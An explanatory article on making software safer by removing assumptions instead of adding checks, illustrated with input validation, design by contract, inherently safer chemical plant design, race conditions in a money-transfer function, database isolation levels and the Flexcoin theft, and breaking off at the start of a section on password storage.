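# Removing assumptions or adding checks: two ways to make software and AI systems safer

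## What it means to remove an assumption rather than check it

Every computer program depends on things its author does not control. A program that divides one number by another needs the second number not to be zero, and a program that reads a settings file needs the file to exist. A bank's transfer routine may create money out of nothing if two transfers reach the same account at the same moment. An *assumption* is a statement about the inputs, the environment or the program itself that must be true for the program to be safe.

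Engineers can deal with an assumption in two ways. They can keep the design and add safeguards, such as code that inspects incoming data or tools that search the source code for mistakes, or they can change the design so that it stays safe whether or not the assumption is true. Similarly, a shopkeeper with a weak back door can pay a guard to stand there every night or brick up the door. Chemical engineers have studied this choice systematically since the 1970s. AI developers face it too, since they can train a model to refuse a dangerous request or try to build one that cannot fulfil it.

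Some people who write about AI safety claim that removing one assumption does far more good than adding one check. The accompanying method has four steps. The engineer first describes the objectives, which include what the system should do and what limits its behaviour must respect. The engineer then looks for assumptions, which is the hard part because most are never written down. The third step is to validate each assumption by asking whether it always holds. Finally, the engineer removes every assumption the design can do without, including those that passed validation. For example, helicopter engines rarely stop in flight, but it is still good that a pilot can land after the engine has stopped.

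The claim is a rule of thumb supported by an argument but no measurements. Engineers use the term *safety argument* for the reasoning, including its assumptions, by which a system's builders hope to show that it is safe. In *Security Mindset*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, abramdemski writes that such an argument should have as few assumptions as possible, since each is another chance to be wrong, and that each should be very certain on its own. For example, if an argument has ten assumptions, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is almost 10%. Adding a check does not reduce the number of assumptions. It replaces "this number is never zero" with "this check catches every case in which the number is zero", which may be much safer to rely on, or may not be.

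### The basic terms, with a line of code for each

Suppose an online shop ranks its products by their average rating. For each product, its program adds up the ratings and divides by the number of ratings. A new product has no ratings, so the program divides by zero and stops. The code below uses a simplified notation that resembles several real programming languages.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
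|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A statement that must be true for the program to be safe | `average = total / count` (here, that `count` is not 0) |
| Runtime check | Code that tests a statement while the program runs and reacts if it is false | `if count == 0: show("no ratings yet")` |
| Input validation | A runtime check on data that arrives from outside the program | `if rating not in [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]: reject(rating)` |
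| Exception handling | Code that takes over when an operation signals an error | `try: average = total / count; on DivisionByZero: average = none` |
| Static analysis | Examining code for faults without running it | `analyse("ranking")` gives "line 12: count may be 0" |

Static analysis happens before the program runs, and it helps only if somebody reads the warning and changes the code. Exception handling happens after an operation has failed, so anything the program did before the failure stays in effect unless the handler undoes it.

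The validation line in the table is an *allowlist*, which permits only the values it lists. A *blocklist* refuses the values it lists and permits the rest, so `if rating in [0, 6]: reject(rating)` rejects 0 and 6 but lets through −1 and 7. The blocklist is safe only if its author thought of every harmful value. An allowlist removes that assumption, but it is still a runtime check, and the values it lists must still be harmless.

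### A test for telling the strategies apart

One question separates removing an assumption from checking it: if the statement turned out false, would the system still be safe?

With a runtime check in place, the program is safe even if the statement that every product has at least one rating is false, provided the check works. The program still divides by `count`, so `count` must still be nonzero at that moment. Safety now depends on having the check before every such division, including any added later, and on the reaction to a failed check being harmless.

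The shop could instead compute `score = total / (count + 1)`. A product without ratings then gets a score of 0, and the program keeps running. This change *removes* the assumption, because the ranking works whether or not the statement is true. However, the score is no longer an average. A single five-star rating gives 2.5, while a hundred of them give about 4.95. That may be an improvement for a ranking, but a shop that has promised to display true averages cannot use this formula. The new line still relies on `count` never being −1. This is a *residual assumption*, meaning whatever a design still relies on after an engineer has removed or moved an assumption.

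A third possibility is to let the database compute the average. In SQL, the language most programs use to communicate with databases, the average of no rows is a special empty value, so no division by zero occurs. The shop's own program no longer depends on the statement being true, but it does depend on the database handling the empty case as specified, and it has to display an empty value sensibly. This is called *moving* an assumption, which means changing the design so that another component has to take care of it. The database becomes a *trusted component*, a part whose failure makes the whole system unsafe. This is often a good choice, since a widely used database has been tested far more than one shop's ranking code. But it is easy to mistake for removing the assumption, because the dangerous line is gone from the file the engineer is looking at.

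### Checking once and keeping the result

One programming technique combines a single check with a redesign of all the code that follows it. Alexis King's *Parse, don't validate* (2019) explains it in Haskell. Haskell's compiler (the program that translates source text into something a computer can run) examines the *type* of every value, such as a number, a text or a list of texts.

King's example is a function named `head`, which returns the first element of a list. An empty list has no first element, and the Haskell compiler's static analysis warns that the obvious definition leaves this case out. The simplest repair is to let `head` return either an element or nothing, which makes the function safe but requires every caller to handle the "nothing". King describes a program that reads a list of configuration directories when it starts and immediately checks that the list is not empty.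 When the program later calls `head`, the programmer still has to write a branch for the empty case, with an error message saying that this should never happen. If somebody later deletes the early check, that branch can run, and only a test suite or an attentive reader will catch the change.

The better repair, in King's view, alters what `head` accepts. Haskell has a type for lists with at least one element:

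`data NonEmpty a = a :| [a]`

A value of this type consists of one element and an ordinary list that may be empty, so it cannot be constructed without a first element. The program converts its ordinary list into a `NonEmpty` list once, when it reads the list, and stops with an error if the conversion fails. After that, the type records that the list passed this check. If somebody deletes the check, the function that reads the directories can no longer produce a `NonEmpty` list, and the program does not compile.

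In King's slogan "parse, don't validate," validating means testing the data and discarding the result, while parsing means running the same test and returning a more precise value that records the result. Similarly, a programmer can forget to call a function that scans a list for repeated keys, but no scan is needed if the data structure can hold only one value per key.

The answer to the test question is mixed for King's program. `head` no longer relies on the assumption, but the program still performs a runtime check at its boundary, so an empty setting is safe only if stopping with an error is safe. The program also now relies on the compiler to be correct. Where a type cannot easily express a condition, such as a whole number lying between two limits, King recommends a small module that performs the check and provides the only way to create such a value. The guarantee then depends on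 that module being correct.

It also matters where a program checks its input. King borrows the term "shotgun parsing" from security researchers for programs that scatter checks through their working code in the hope that one of them will catch each bad case. Such a program may act on the valid part of an input before it finds the invalid part. It must then undo what it did, which is often possible for a database change but not for a sent email. King does not recommend removing assumptions in every case, though, and doubts that it is worth rebuilding a whole application to get rid of one "impossible" error.

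### What checks cost

Textbooks on *defensive programming* used to recommend testing everything, even what the caller had already tested. Meyer rejected this advice in *Applying “Design by Contract”* (1992). He argued that each check is more software that can itself go wrong while the program runs, which creates a need for further checks, and so on without end. He regarded complexity as the worst enemy of reliability, and he complained of programs in which a reader can hardly find the code that does the useful work among the error-checking.

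Meyer instead proposes writing a contract between each routine and the code that calls it. A *precondition* is what the caller must guarantee, and a *postcondition* is what the routine guarantees in return. Exactly one side is responsible for each condition. For example, if a routine that adds a node to a tree has the precondition that the node exists, the routine should not test for it again. If the routine is meant to handle a missing node, its ordinary code should do so, and the node's existence should not be a precondition. The caller does not always need a test either, since an earlier step may already have made the condition true. In the terms set out above, Meyer keeps the assumption but makes it the caller's responsibility and puts it in writing.

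His evidence is his experience with Eiffel, a programming language he designed around contracts. The article makes a good case that checks have drawbacks, but it gives no failure counts to show how large they are. It also describes how a correct check can fail. A program tests whether a queue has room and, if it does, adds an item. If several processors share the queue, another one may fill it between the test and the addition, and the program then tries to add an item to a full queue.

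In *Defensive Checking Versus Input Validation*, a paper on the programming language C++, Khlebnikov and Lakos (2020) distinguish two kinds of test that look identical in code. A defensive check tests something that is true in any correct program, for instance that a list is in order after the program has sorted it. If the program has no faults, the check never fails, and the program's owner may switch it off to gain speed. Input validation tests something that depends on the outside world, such as what a user types. Even a correct program can receive bad input, so validation has to stay on permanently.

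The confusion causes harm because C++ has a convenient tool for defensive checks, `assert`, which engineers can disable in the finished product. If a programmer uses `assert` to check user input, the program will reject bad input in testing but accept it in production if the checks are disabled. Both authors work at the financial data company Bloomberg, and they write that its internal defect reports show this misuse is a frequent cause of major outages. They publish no counts and have no figures from other companies.

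They largely agree with Meyer about redundant checks, and add another reason to avoid them. Code that tries to recover from a program's own faults runs only when the program is faulty, so it almost never runs, is hard to test, and is especially likely to contain mistakes. Their example is a function that finds the smallest number in a range. The search takes a few lines, but the fully defended version has seven error exits, two of which signal that the algorithm itself has failed.

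Yet the same paper includes an example that supports redundant checks. A function averages two whole numbers by a method meant to avoid overflow (a result too large for the computer's number format). An `assert` then compares the answer with the simple formula wherever that formula is safe to use. The overflow-avoiding method is wrong. For −2 and 1 it gives −1, while the simple formula gives 0, and running the function on those numbers with the check enabled exposes the error immediately. So the case against redundant checks is strongest for those that try to keep a faulty program working while it is in use. Checks that only report a fault, while someone can still fix it, are much easier to defend.

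Neither argument applies to validating outside data, because a contract binds two pieces of code that one team can inspect, not strangers on the internet. However, the boundary between inside and outside can move. Khlebnikov and Lakos describe a service that spends too long at start-up validating its configuration file. Its owners can drop the validation if they package the file with the program, test the two as a unit and never change either afterwards. Anyone who edits the packaged file by hand, however carefully, must put the whole package through testing again. The program is now simpler and faster, but the assumption that the file is valid has again been moved, this time to the people who must follow the release procedure.

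### An older rule from chemical plants and weapons

Large accidents led engineers outside computing to a similar preference. In 1974 a leak of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, caused a huge explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England. The plant held so much cyclohexane because only a little of it reacted on each pass, and the rest had to go round again. Ten years later, methyl isocyanate, a toxic intermediate product, escaped from a plant at Bhopal in India. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, points out in *Inherently Safer Plants* that storing it was convenient but not essential. Kletz drew the lesson that designers should try to avoid a hazard before they add equipment to control it. His motto was that what you don't have can't leak. Designers can use less of the dangerous material, use a safer one, use the same one in a milder form, or do without the dangerous operation.

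One of Kletz's examples fits the test question almost exactly. A plant purifies helium by passing it over very cold carbon. If the impurities contain more oxygen than nitrogen, the carbon takes up the oxygen, and carbon mixed with oxygen can explode. The plant is therefore safe only while an assumption about its input is true. An engineer could check that assumption by adding an instrument that measures the oxygen and shuts a valve if there is too much. Replacing the carbon with silica gel, which does not burn, rules out that explosion whatever the helium contains. But silica gel purifies helium less efficiently, so this redesign has a drawback too.

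Kletz uses the term "inherently safe" strictly. A water spray against fire is an active safeguard, since someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive, because it works just by being there, but he does not call it inherently safe, since it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can take it down and forget to put it back. Only a material that does not burn removes the possibility of that fire. Kletz also calls his suggestions aims and not panaceas, and some hazards cannot be removed, such as the flammability of petrol, which is the reason people buy it.

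The United States military turned the preference into a formal ranking. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers cite by its number, MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident, and lists the remedies in order of decreasing effectiveness:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. If that is not feasible, alter the design so that an accident becomes less likely or less severe.
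3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the accident as it unfolds.
4. Add devices that warn people.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective clothing.

A hazard brings an assumption with it. If a tank holds poison, safety depends on the assumption that the tank never leaks. Removing the tank makes that assumption unnecessary.

The standard also grades the probability of an accident, from "frequent" at level A to "improbable" at level E, which generally means less than one in a million. A further level, F or "eliminated", is for accidents that can no longer happen. Training, warnings and protective clothing cannot move an accident to level F. The distinction matters because the standard's risk table still counts an accident that could kill as a medium risk when it is improbable. The ranking remains in use, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to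 the standard in a safety supplement of May 2026.

Hendershot (2004) writes in *Inherently Safer Design* that the ranking of remedies by effectiveness usually holds but not always, and that a design is safer only with respect to a particular hazard. For example, replacing a flammable solvent with highly compressed carbon dioxide removes the fire hazard but introduces high pressure. In the 1930s, refrigerator manufacturers replaced toxic and flammable coolants with chlorofluorocarbons, which removed those hazards but turned out decades later to damage the environment.

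Hendershot gives another example of an added safeguard causing harm. Early car air bags worked as intended, but they sometimes injured or killed small people, mostly women and children, in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them seriously.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A small formula puts these considerations on one scale. Suppose that an assumption turns out false with probability *q* in a given year, that a check safely handles a share *c* of those cases, and that the check itself causes failures with probability *a*. The remaining risk is roughly

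*q*(1 − *c*) + *a*

The first part is what the check fails to catch, and the second is what the check adds, such as Meyer's faulty extra code or Hendershot's air bag. All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | *q* | *c* | *a* | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| One check | 1% | 90% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| One very thorough check | 1% | 99% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
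| One check on a rare failure | 0.01% | 90% | 0.02% | 0.021% |
| Two checks that miss different cases independently | 1% | 99% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Two checks that miss the same cases | 1% | 90% | 0.04% | 0.14% |

One ordinary check lowers the risk from 1% to 0.12%. A redesign that removes the assumption is therefore safer only if its own failure rate, including new mistakes and remaining assumptions, is below 0.12%. That is hard for new code that replaces something old and well tested. With a very thorough check, the redesign's failure rate would have to be below 0.03%, because the check lowers the risk to that level. Most of the remaining risk comes from the check itself.

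The row for the rare failure supports Meyer. Without any check, the risk would be 0.01%, so the check roughly doubles it. A check reduces risk only when *a* is smaller than *q* times *c*, and a programmer who guards against everything conceivable will add many checks that don't meet this condition.

The last two rows concern *defence in depth*, which means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. If two checks each miss 10% of the bad cases, and their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If both miss the same cases, together they still miss 10%. Safeguards that tend to fail on the same inputs show *correlated failure*. In the table's example of this, the second check does slightly more harm than good because it adds its own faults and catches nothing new. Real pairs of checks mostly fall somewhere in between, and an engineer can't tell where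 from each check's performance alone.

The analysis so far treats bad inputs as accidents. An attacker makes the assumption false on purpose, so *q* is no longer small, and then looks for inputs that the check misses. A check that stops 90% of random bad inputs will stop an attacker only until they find one of the other 10%, which they can then reuse. A second check helps only if it misses different inputs from the first, because the attacker must then find an input that both miss, if one exists. A redesign that removes the assumption stops the inputs that exploited it from working, but the attacker will then target whatever the new design still relies on.

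## A money transfer: database transactions and what they still assume

The people who propose the four-step method illustrate it with a function that moves money from one account to another. It has two objectives. The total of all balances must stay the same, and only the owner of an account may send money from it. With the variables renamed, the first version looks like this:

```
transfer(sender, signature, amount, recipient):
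    if amount < 0: return
    if not validate(sender, signature): return
    balance = db.get(sender)
    if balance < amount: return
    db.set(sender, balance - amount)
    db.set(recipient, db.get(recipient) + amount)
```

Here `db.get` reads a balance from the database and `db.set` writes one. The function rejects negative amounts, which would pull money out of the recipient's account. It then checks the sender's signature and whether the sender has enough money. The function works as long as requests come one at a time and nothing fails halfway.

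### Two transfers at once

Suppose Alice has 100 and Bob has nothing. Two requests, A and B, arrive at the same moment, each to send 99 from Alice to Bob. Web servers usually handle many requests at once, so the steps of A and B can alternate.

| Request A | Request B | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads Alice's balance as 100 | | 100 | 0 |
| | reads Alice's balance as 100 | 100 | 0 |
| sets Alice's balance to 1 | | 1 | 0 |
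| | sets Alice's balance to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| reads Bob's balance as 0 and sets it to 99 | | 1 | 99 |
| | reads Bob's balance as 99 and sets it to 198 | 1 | 198 |

Alice and Bob had 100 between them and now have 199. Both requests passed the balance check, correctly both times, but the function then relied on that result staying correct until it had written the new balance. Meyer's queue has the same fault, because another processor could fill it just after a program had tested it for room. Programmers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on the order in which the steps happen to run.

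Running the same steps in another order can lose money. If Alice has 200 and two requests each transfer 99 from her to Bob, the program can subtract both amounts correctly, leaving her with 2. But if both requests then read Bob's balance as 0 before either updates it, both set it to 99, and 99 is lost.

A crash can do the same with a single request. If the computer loses power between the two `db.set` lines, Alice has 1, Bob has nothing, and 99 has disappeared. If the two lines were swapped, the same crash would create 99 instead. An exception handler could give Alice her money back after an ordinary error, but it can't run once the computer has lost power.

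Even experienced people can misjudge which line is dangerous. The method's proponents list the assumption that the line taking money from the sender never fails with an error. A reader replied that an error there can be harmless if it happens before the database has written anything, and that an error on the last line is more worrying.

### What a transaction guarantees

A *transaction* is a group of database operations that the database treats as one unit. The program marks where the group begins. At the end it either *commits* the transaction, which makes all the changes permanent, or *rolls it back*, which undoes all of them.

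Database engineers sum up the guarantees in the acronym ACID. *Atomicity* means that either all the changes take effect or none do. *Consistency* means that a correctly written transaction leaves the data obeying its rules. *Isolation* limits how much transactions running at the same time can affect one another. *Durability* means that committed changes survive a crash.

The improved transfer function keeps the first two checks and puts the rest into a transaction:

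```
    with db.transaction as tx:
        balance = tx.get(sender)
        if balance < amount: return
        db.set(sender, safeSub(balance, amount))
        db.set(recipient, safeAdd(db.get(recipient), amount))
```

If the computer now fails after the function takes money from Alice, the database discards that change when it restarts. The function no longer has to reach its last line for the money to be safe. In the previous section's terms, the redesign moves this assumption to the database, which becomes a trusted component.

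The code may not work that way, however, because it opens a transaction called `tx` but writes through `db`. Some libraries include everything inside the block in the transaction anyway, but in others `db` is a separate connection and each `db.set` commits immediately on its own. The transaction then contains only a single read, and a crash between the two writes loses 99 as before. The program can also hang if `tx` has locked Alice's balance, because the write through `db` waits for the transaction to end, and the transaction can't end until the write finishes. Using `tx` throughout solves both problems, but a test with one user and no crash may never reveal them.

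### Isolation levels

Even after that correction, two simultaneous transfers can still create money, depending on the *isolation level*, a setting that determines how strictly the database keeps transactions apart. The SQL standard defines four levels: Read Uncommitted, Read Committed, Repeatable Read and Serializable. Serializable, the strictest, guarantees the same result as running the transactions one at a time in some order.

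PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, runs at the Read Committed level by default. According to its manual page *Transaction Isolation*, each query at this level reads the data that other transactions had committed when the query began. Requests A and B can therefore both read Alice's balance as 100. After A writes 1, B must wait for A to commit before writing to the same row. But B has already calculated Alice's new balance, so it then writes 1 too. It next reads Bob's balance, which is now 99, and sets it to 198. The total is again 199, despite the transaction.

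Warszawski and Bailis open *ACIDRain* (2017) with almost the same example. Two withdrawals of 99 from a balance of 100 both succeed, so the account pays out 198. They show the code with and without a transaction and point out that both versions fail at the Read Committed isolation level or below, unless the programmer adds explicit locking.

Isolation levels with the same name can also behave differently in different databases. At Repeatable Read, PostgreSQL cancels request B because Alice's row has changed since B began, which prevents the double transfer. The default level in MySQL, another popular database, is also called Repeatable Read, but Warszawski and Bailis made one update overwrite another at that level. They concluded that MySQL's default behaves like Read Committed in such cases. When they wrote, Oracle's main database and SAP HANA did not offer true serializability at any setting.

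To show that the transfer is safe, we therefore have to state which database and isolation level it uses, as well as that it uses a transaction. The function doesn't specify the database or the isolation level.

### What the transaction leaves alone

`safeSub` and `safeAdd` subtract and add with a runtime check that signals an error if the result is too large or too small for the computer's number format. The check in `safeSub` is redundant here because the amount is between 0 and Alice's balance, so subtracting it can't overflow. The check in `safeAdd` is needed because Bob's balance could already be close to the limit. When `safeAdd` signals an error, Alice's money has already left her account, so the transaction has to undo that step. The check is therefore safe only if the writes belong to the transaction.

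The tests have another gap if the program stores amounts as floating-point numbers. That format includes a special value called "not a number", which is never smaller or larger than any other value. The two tests form a small blocklist that rejects amounts below zero or above Alice's balance, so "not a number" passes both and can turn both balances into "not a number". An allowlist that accepts an amount only if it is above zero and no larger than the balance would reject it.

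The signature check has a more serious weakness. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that others can verify. `validate` receives the sender and the signature, but neither the amount nor the recipient. If the signature covers only the sender, anyone who has seen one of Alice's requests can copy her signature into a new request that sends any amount to any account. Even if the signature also covers the amount and the recipient, the request can be sent again, and Bob could collect the same payment twice. The method's proponents note that their example trusts signature validation. A database transaction doesn't help, since it executes a forged request just as reliably as a genuine one. Alice's signature has to cover the sender, the recipient, the amount and a number that the bank accepts only once.

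### Five repairs

*Row locking* is the repair closest to the original code. The program reads Alice's balance with a special command:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE id = 'alice' FOR UPDATE`

`FOR UPDATE` locks the row until the transaction ends. Request B uses the same command, so it waits, then reads 1 instead of 100 and stops. The lock does not block ordinary reads, so another function that reads Alice's balance without `FOR UPDATE` still gets the old value and may later overwrite the new one.

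Locks can also make transactions block each other. If Alice pays Bob while Bob pays Alice, each transaction may lock its sender's row and then wait for the other row. Neither can finish, so the database has to cancel one of them. This is called a *deadlock*, and programmers can avoid it by always locking accounts in the same order, such as by account number.

*Serializable isolation* needs no special commands in the transfer function. The database checks for combinations of reads and writes that could not have occurred if the transactions had run one at a time, and cancels a transaction when it finds one. This also protects rules that involve several rows. Suppose a bank lets a customer overdraw one account as long as her two accounts together stay above zero. If she makes two withdrawals at the same time, one from each account, both transactions may read a total that is large enough. Because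 they change different rows, PostgreSQL's Repeatable Read allows both, while Serializable cancels one.

The program has to run a cancelled transaction again. PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* stresses that the program must repeat the whole transaction, including the code that decides what to write, which is why the database doesn't retry automatically. Under heavy load, a transaction may need several attempts. A function that emails Bob a receipt before committing could send him one for every attempt.

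A *single conditional update* does the check and the subtraction in one command:

`UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 99 WHERE id = 'alice' AND balance >= 99`

Request B again waits for A, but PostgreSQL then tests the condition against the updated row. Alice has only 1 left, so B changes nothing. The program must check how many rows the command changed before it credits Bob, or it will give him 99 without deducting it from Alice. Both commands still belong in one transaction, because a crash could occur between them.

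A *database constraint* is a rule that the database enforces on every write, whichever program makes it. The obvious constraint here is that no balance may fall below zero, but it would not have stopped the double transfer, because requests A and B both set Alice's balance to 1, which is a legal value. Cheng, Han and colleagues, in *Developer’s Responsibility or Database’s Responsibility* (2023), distinguish between two ways of making an update. If the program writes a value it calculated earlier, one update is silently lost. If it tells the database to subtract 99 from the current balance, two subtractions give −98, which a constraint can reject.

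A *request identifier* keeps one intended transfer from being made twice. Suppose Alice has 200, wants to send 99 once, and clicks the button twice because the page is slow. All the repairs so far would let her send 198, because two such transfers are allowed. Cheng and colleagues found this fault in a shop where a second click on "purchase" produced a second order. A transfer can also be repeated if the connection breaks just after the database commits, because the program can't tell whether the transfer went through and may try again.

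To prevent duplicate transfers, the payment page creates a random identifier before Alice clicks and sends the same one with every attempt. The program stores the identifier in a table that allows no duplicates, in the same transaction that changes the balances. A repeated click then fails at that step and changes nothing, and the program can report the result of the first click. If Alice's signature also covers the identifier, nobody can reuse the signature.

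| Repair | Effect on the assumption that nobody changes Alice's balance between reading and writing | What the design still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Row locking | Moves it to the database, which makes other requests wait | Every function that changes balances takes the lock before it reads |
| Serializable isolation with retries | Moves it to the database, which cancels conflicting requests | Other transactions on the accounts use the same level, and the program repeats cancelled ones in full |
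| Single conditional update | Moves it to the database, even at Read Committed | The program checks the number of changed rows |
| Constraint against negative balances | Leaves it in place and checks for one symptom | The program subtracts from the current balance instead of writing an old result |
| Request identifier | Leaves it in place, but removes the assumption that each request arrives only once | Repeated attempts carry the same identifier, and new transfers a new one |

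For the transfer function, few designs would work better than a conditional update combined with a request identifier. Preventing an overdraft no longer depends on the isolation level, and the function no longer holds a copy of the balance that can go out of date. A bank with rules that span several accounts has a stronger reason to choose serializable isolation.

The method's proponents wrote that their transaction reduced the complexity of the code. A reader objected that it hides complexity rather than removing it, and that it adds its own failure modes, even if the code as a whole becomes simpler. The author agreed and considered `safeSub` and `safeAdd` similar, since they take more code and probably run more slowly but work safely in a wider range of situations. The reader's description is more accurate, because locking, conflict detection and crash recovery still happen inside the database.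 Moving them there is worthwhile if the database's developers handle them better than the bank's programmers would, and if those programmers use the database correctly. The evidence mostly concerns the second condition.

### The Flexcoin theft

Flexcoin, which called itself the world's first bitcoin bank, lost 896 bitcoins on 2 March 2014 and closed. CIO's *Withdrawal vulnerabilities enabled bitcoin theft from Flexcoin Poloniex* values them at around US$600,000 and reports the company's account of the theft. The attacker opened an account, deposited some bitcoins, and sent thousands of simultaneous requests to transfer them to a second account. Flexcoin's software credited the second account several times before it updated the balance of the first. The attacker repeated this with more accounts and increasing amounts, then withdrew the coins.

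An honest customer might trigger a race once in a long while, but somebody who tries thousands of times almost certainly will. Hacking, Distributed's *Another one bites the dust flexcoin* (2014), a blog post by a database researcher, adds that an ordinary security audit might have missed the flaw, because the attacker did only what customers were allowed to do. The researcher blames databases that offered no transactions at the time, such as MongoDB, and recommends a competitor called HyperDex. But the researcher infers the kind of database Flexcoin used from the pattern of the attack, and Flexcoin's statement doesn't mention one. The same race can happen on a database with excellent support for transactions if the programmer doesn't use them.

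Flexcoin did not lose all its bitcoins, although Warszawski and Bailis write that it did. According to the company's statement, quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Bitcoin bank Flexcoin shuts down after attackers loot 570000 from hot wallet* (2014), the attacker emptied the "hot wallet", which was connected to the internet. Flexcoin kept other coins offline in "cold storage" and promised to return them to their owners. The safety of these coins did not depend on the transfer code being correct. Cold storage had removed that assumption, but the owners could not spend the coins instantly.

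### Races in online shops

Warszawski and Bailis looked for the same kind of fault in 12 popular programs for running an online shop. They installed each program on their own computer, shopped in it, and recorded every command that reached the database. An analysis tool then searched the recordings for steps that could produce an impossible result if several requests ran at once. It flagged a median of 726 pairs of operations per program, and 37 after the researchers restricted it to the data that mattered. They then tried the attacks by hand.

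They tested three rules. A shop's stock count must match its orders, a gift card must not work more often than its limit allows, and a customer must pay for everything in the order. They found 22 ways to break these rules, spread across 11 of the 12 programs. In five cases a customer could, for example, start paying for a pen, add a laptop to the cart at the right moment, and receive both for the price of the pen.

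Only 5 of the 22 vulnerabilities came from a weak isolation level. At their default settings, MySQL, Oracle, PostgreSQL and SAP HANA would all have allowed these five. The strictest isolation level would have prevented all five in MySQL and PostgreSQL, and four in Oracle and SAP HANA. The remaining 17 arose because the programmers had not put all the operations that belonged together into one transaction, so no isolation level could have prevented them. Magento, for example, locked the stock record before changing it, but based its decision on a stock level it had read before the transaction began, which may have been out of date.

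The programs that resisted an attack did so in different ways. Oscar, PrestaShop and WooCommerce read the cart once and calculated both the bill and the delivery from that reading, which removed the assumption that two readings of the cart agree. Magento and Spree read the cart several times but recalculated the total after each reading. Spree also checked a voucher's limit before marking it as used, again afterwards, and a third time near the end of the checkout. The researchers could not break these repeated checks, but reading the cart once is easier to trust because a reader can see why it works.

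The researchers attacked only their own installations, and for 8 of the 22 attacks they slowed the connection to the database by 200 milliseconds to make the race condition easier to exploit. More than two million websites used the 12 programs, but the study doesn't show how many of those sites were vulnerable, because some owners may have changed the code or the database settings. Warszawski and Bailis thought it unlikely that all had done so, because they found no documentation advising it.

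### What programmers do instead

Cheng and colleagues asked whether such races cause trouble without an attacker. They collected 93 bugs from the public records of 46 open-source applications and database tools. One shop owner reported that orders had overwritten each other about five times in roughly 10,000 orders. Cheng and colleagues looked only at software that had such bugs, so their results don't show how common the bugs are overall.

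Programmers fixed 7 of the 93 cases with what the researchers class as stronger isolation. One of these fixes switched to Serializable and one to Repeatable Read, while the other five put existing operations into a transaction. The most common fix was row locking with `FOR UPDATE`, in 22 cases, but the researchers had searched for those words, so their sample probably includes too many such fixes. Other programmers added locks outside the database, version numbers, uniqueness rules or queues that handle conflicting requests one at a time. In three cases, programmers weakened the isolation.

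Many of the discussions don't explain the choice. Those that do are mostly about performance, especially transactions that hold locks too long or deadlock. WooCommerce's developers, for instance, debated whether a lock should expire after a minute or an hour before settling on a queue.

*Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions* examines cases where programmers coordinate requests with their own locks or version checks. It found 91 examples in eight popular web applications, and 53 of them had correctness problems. In 28 cases the consequences were severe, such as charging customers the wrong amount. The locks were often at fault. In Spree, one of the applications, some code used `FOR UPDATE` without opening a transaction, so the database released the lock as soon as the command finished. Spree also had two sets of functions for the same tasks, and it used the locks in the set that produced web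 pages but not in the set that produced data for other programs.

Crashes also caused problems, because a database can roll back only the transactions it manages itself. The researchers identified 31 ways in which a crash could interrupt Broadleaf or Spree halfway, and in 28 of them users would notice the damage. In one, Spree left a payment marked "processing" forever, and the customer could never complete the order.

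The study has no error rate for database transactions doing the same work, so its 58% figure for faulty hand-written coordination doesn't show that transactions are safer. The programmers also often had good reasons to write their own coordination. Ten of the 91 examples spanned several requests, as when a forum user opens a post, edits it for ten minutes and then saves it. A database transaction that stayed open that long would slow down everyone else. The forum software Discourse instead gives each post a version number and refuses the edit if the number has changed. Eight other examples had to keep a database consistent with a separate storage system, which database transactions usually can't do.

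Hand-written coordination was sometimes faster as well. The researchers measured four functions from real applications, both with their original hand-written coordination and with database transactions. The original code handled 63% more requests on average when many requests competed for the same data, but there was little difference otherwise. This is a real advantage for a shop that sells out within seconds, but most shops would give up the database's crash recovery for little gain in speed.

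### Finding the races that remain

Tools can now find many of these faults before an attacker does. *RACEDB* (Chen, Kwon and Lee, 2025) describes one for shops, forums and other web applications written in PHP. The tool works out which database operations depend on each other, including where the program carries a value from one table to another. It then runs suspicious requests one at a time and simultaneously, and compares the results.

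The new tool reported 106 possible races in 14 applications. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 of these as vulnerabilities, of which 18 were new. Another 43 changed data or behaviour without any harm they could demonstrate, and 24 were false alarms. Two older tools found 18 and 17 of the 39. This comparison somewhat favours the new tool, because all 39 came from its own reports, and nobody knows how many races all three tools missed. The new tool also examines only databases, so it can't detect other races, such as one over a file.

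One of the new vulnerabilities, in the shop software Zen Cart, matches the transfer function almost line for line. Zen Cart lets a customer send store credit to someone else as a coupon. The program reads the customer's credit, subtracts the amount, checks that the result is not negative, and writes it back. A customer with $100 who sends $50 twice at the same moment creates two $50 coupons and still has $50 left. No error message appears, and the balance never falls below zero.

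The newest versions of the 14 applications still had 16 of the 39 vulnerabilities when the researchers checked. The tool can show a developer two requests that create money, but someone then has to rewrite the function.

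## Stored passwords: hashing against a protected file

Most repairs to the transfer function moved an assumption to the database, but a website that stores passwords can remove one. The obvious way to check Alice's password when she logs in is to keep a file of everyone's passwords and compare. This is safe only if no attacker ever reads the file.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this password file to explain the two strategies in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. The piece is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

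### From a guarded file to a hash

Coral first describes a programmer with "ordinary paranoia", who imagines an attacker trying to read the password file and puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. Coral objects that the protective code runs less often than other code, so it is more likely to contain bugs, and that there may be a way to read the disk that bypasses it.

Encrypting the file, as Amber suggests, replaces the assumption that an attacker can't read the file with the assumption that an attacker can't get the key. The server has to decrypt a password to check it, so it must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker who steals the file may steal the key too.

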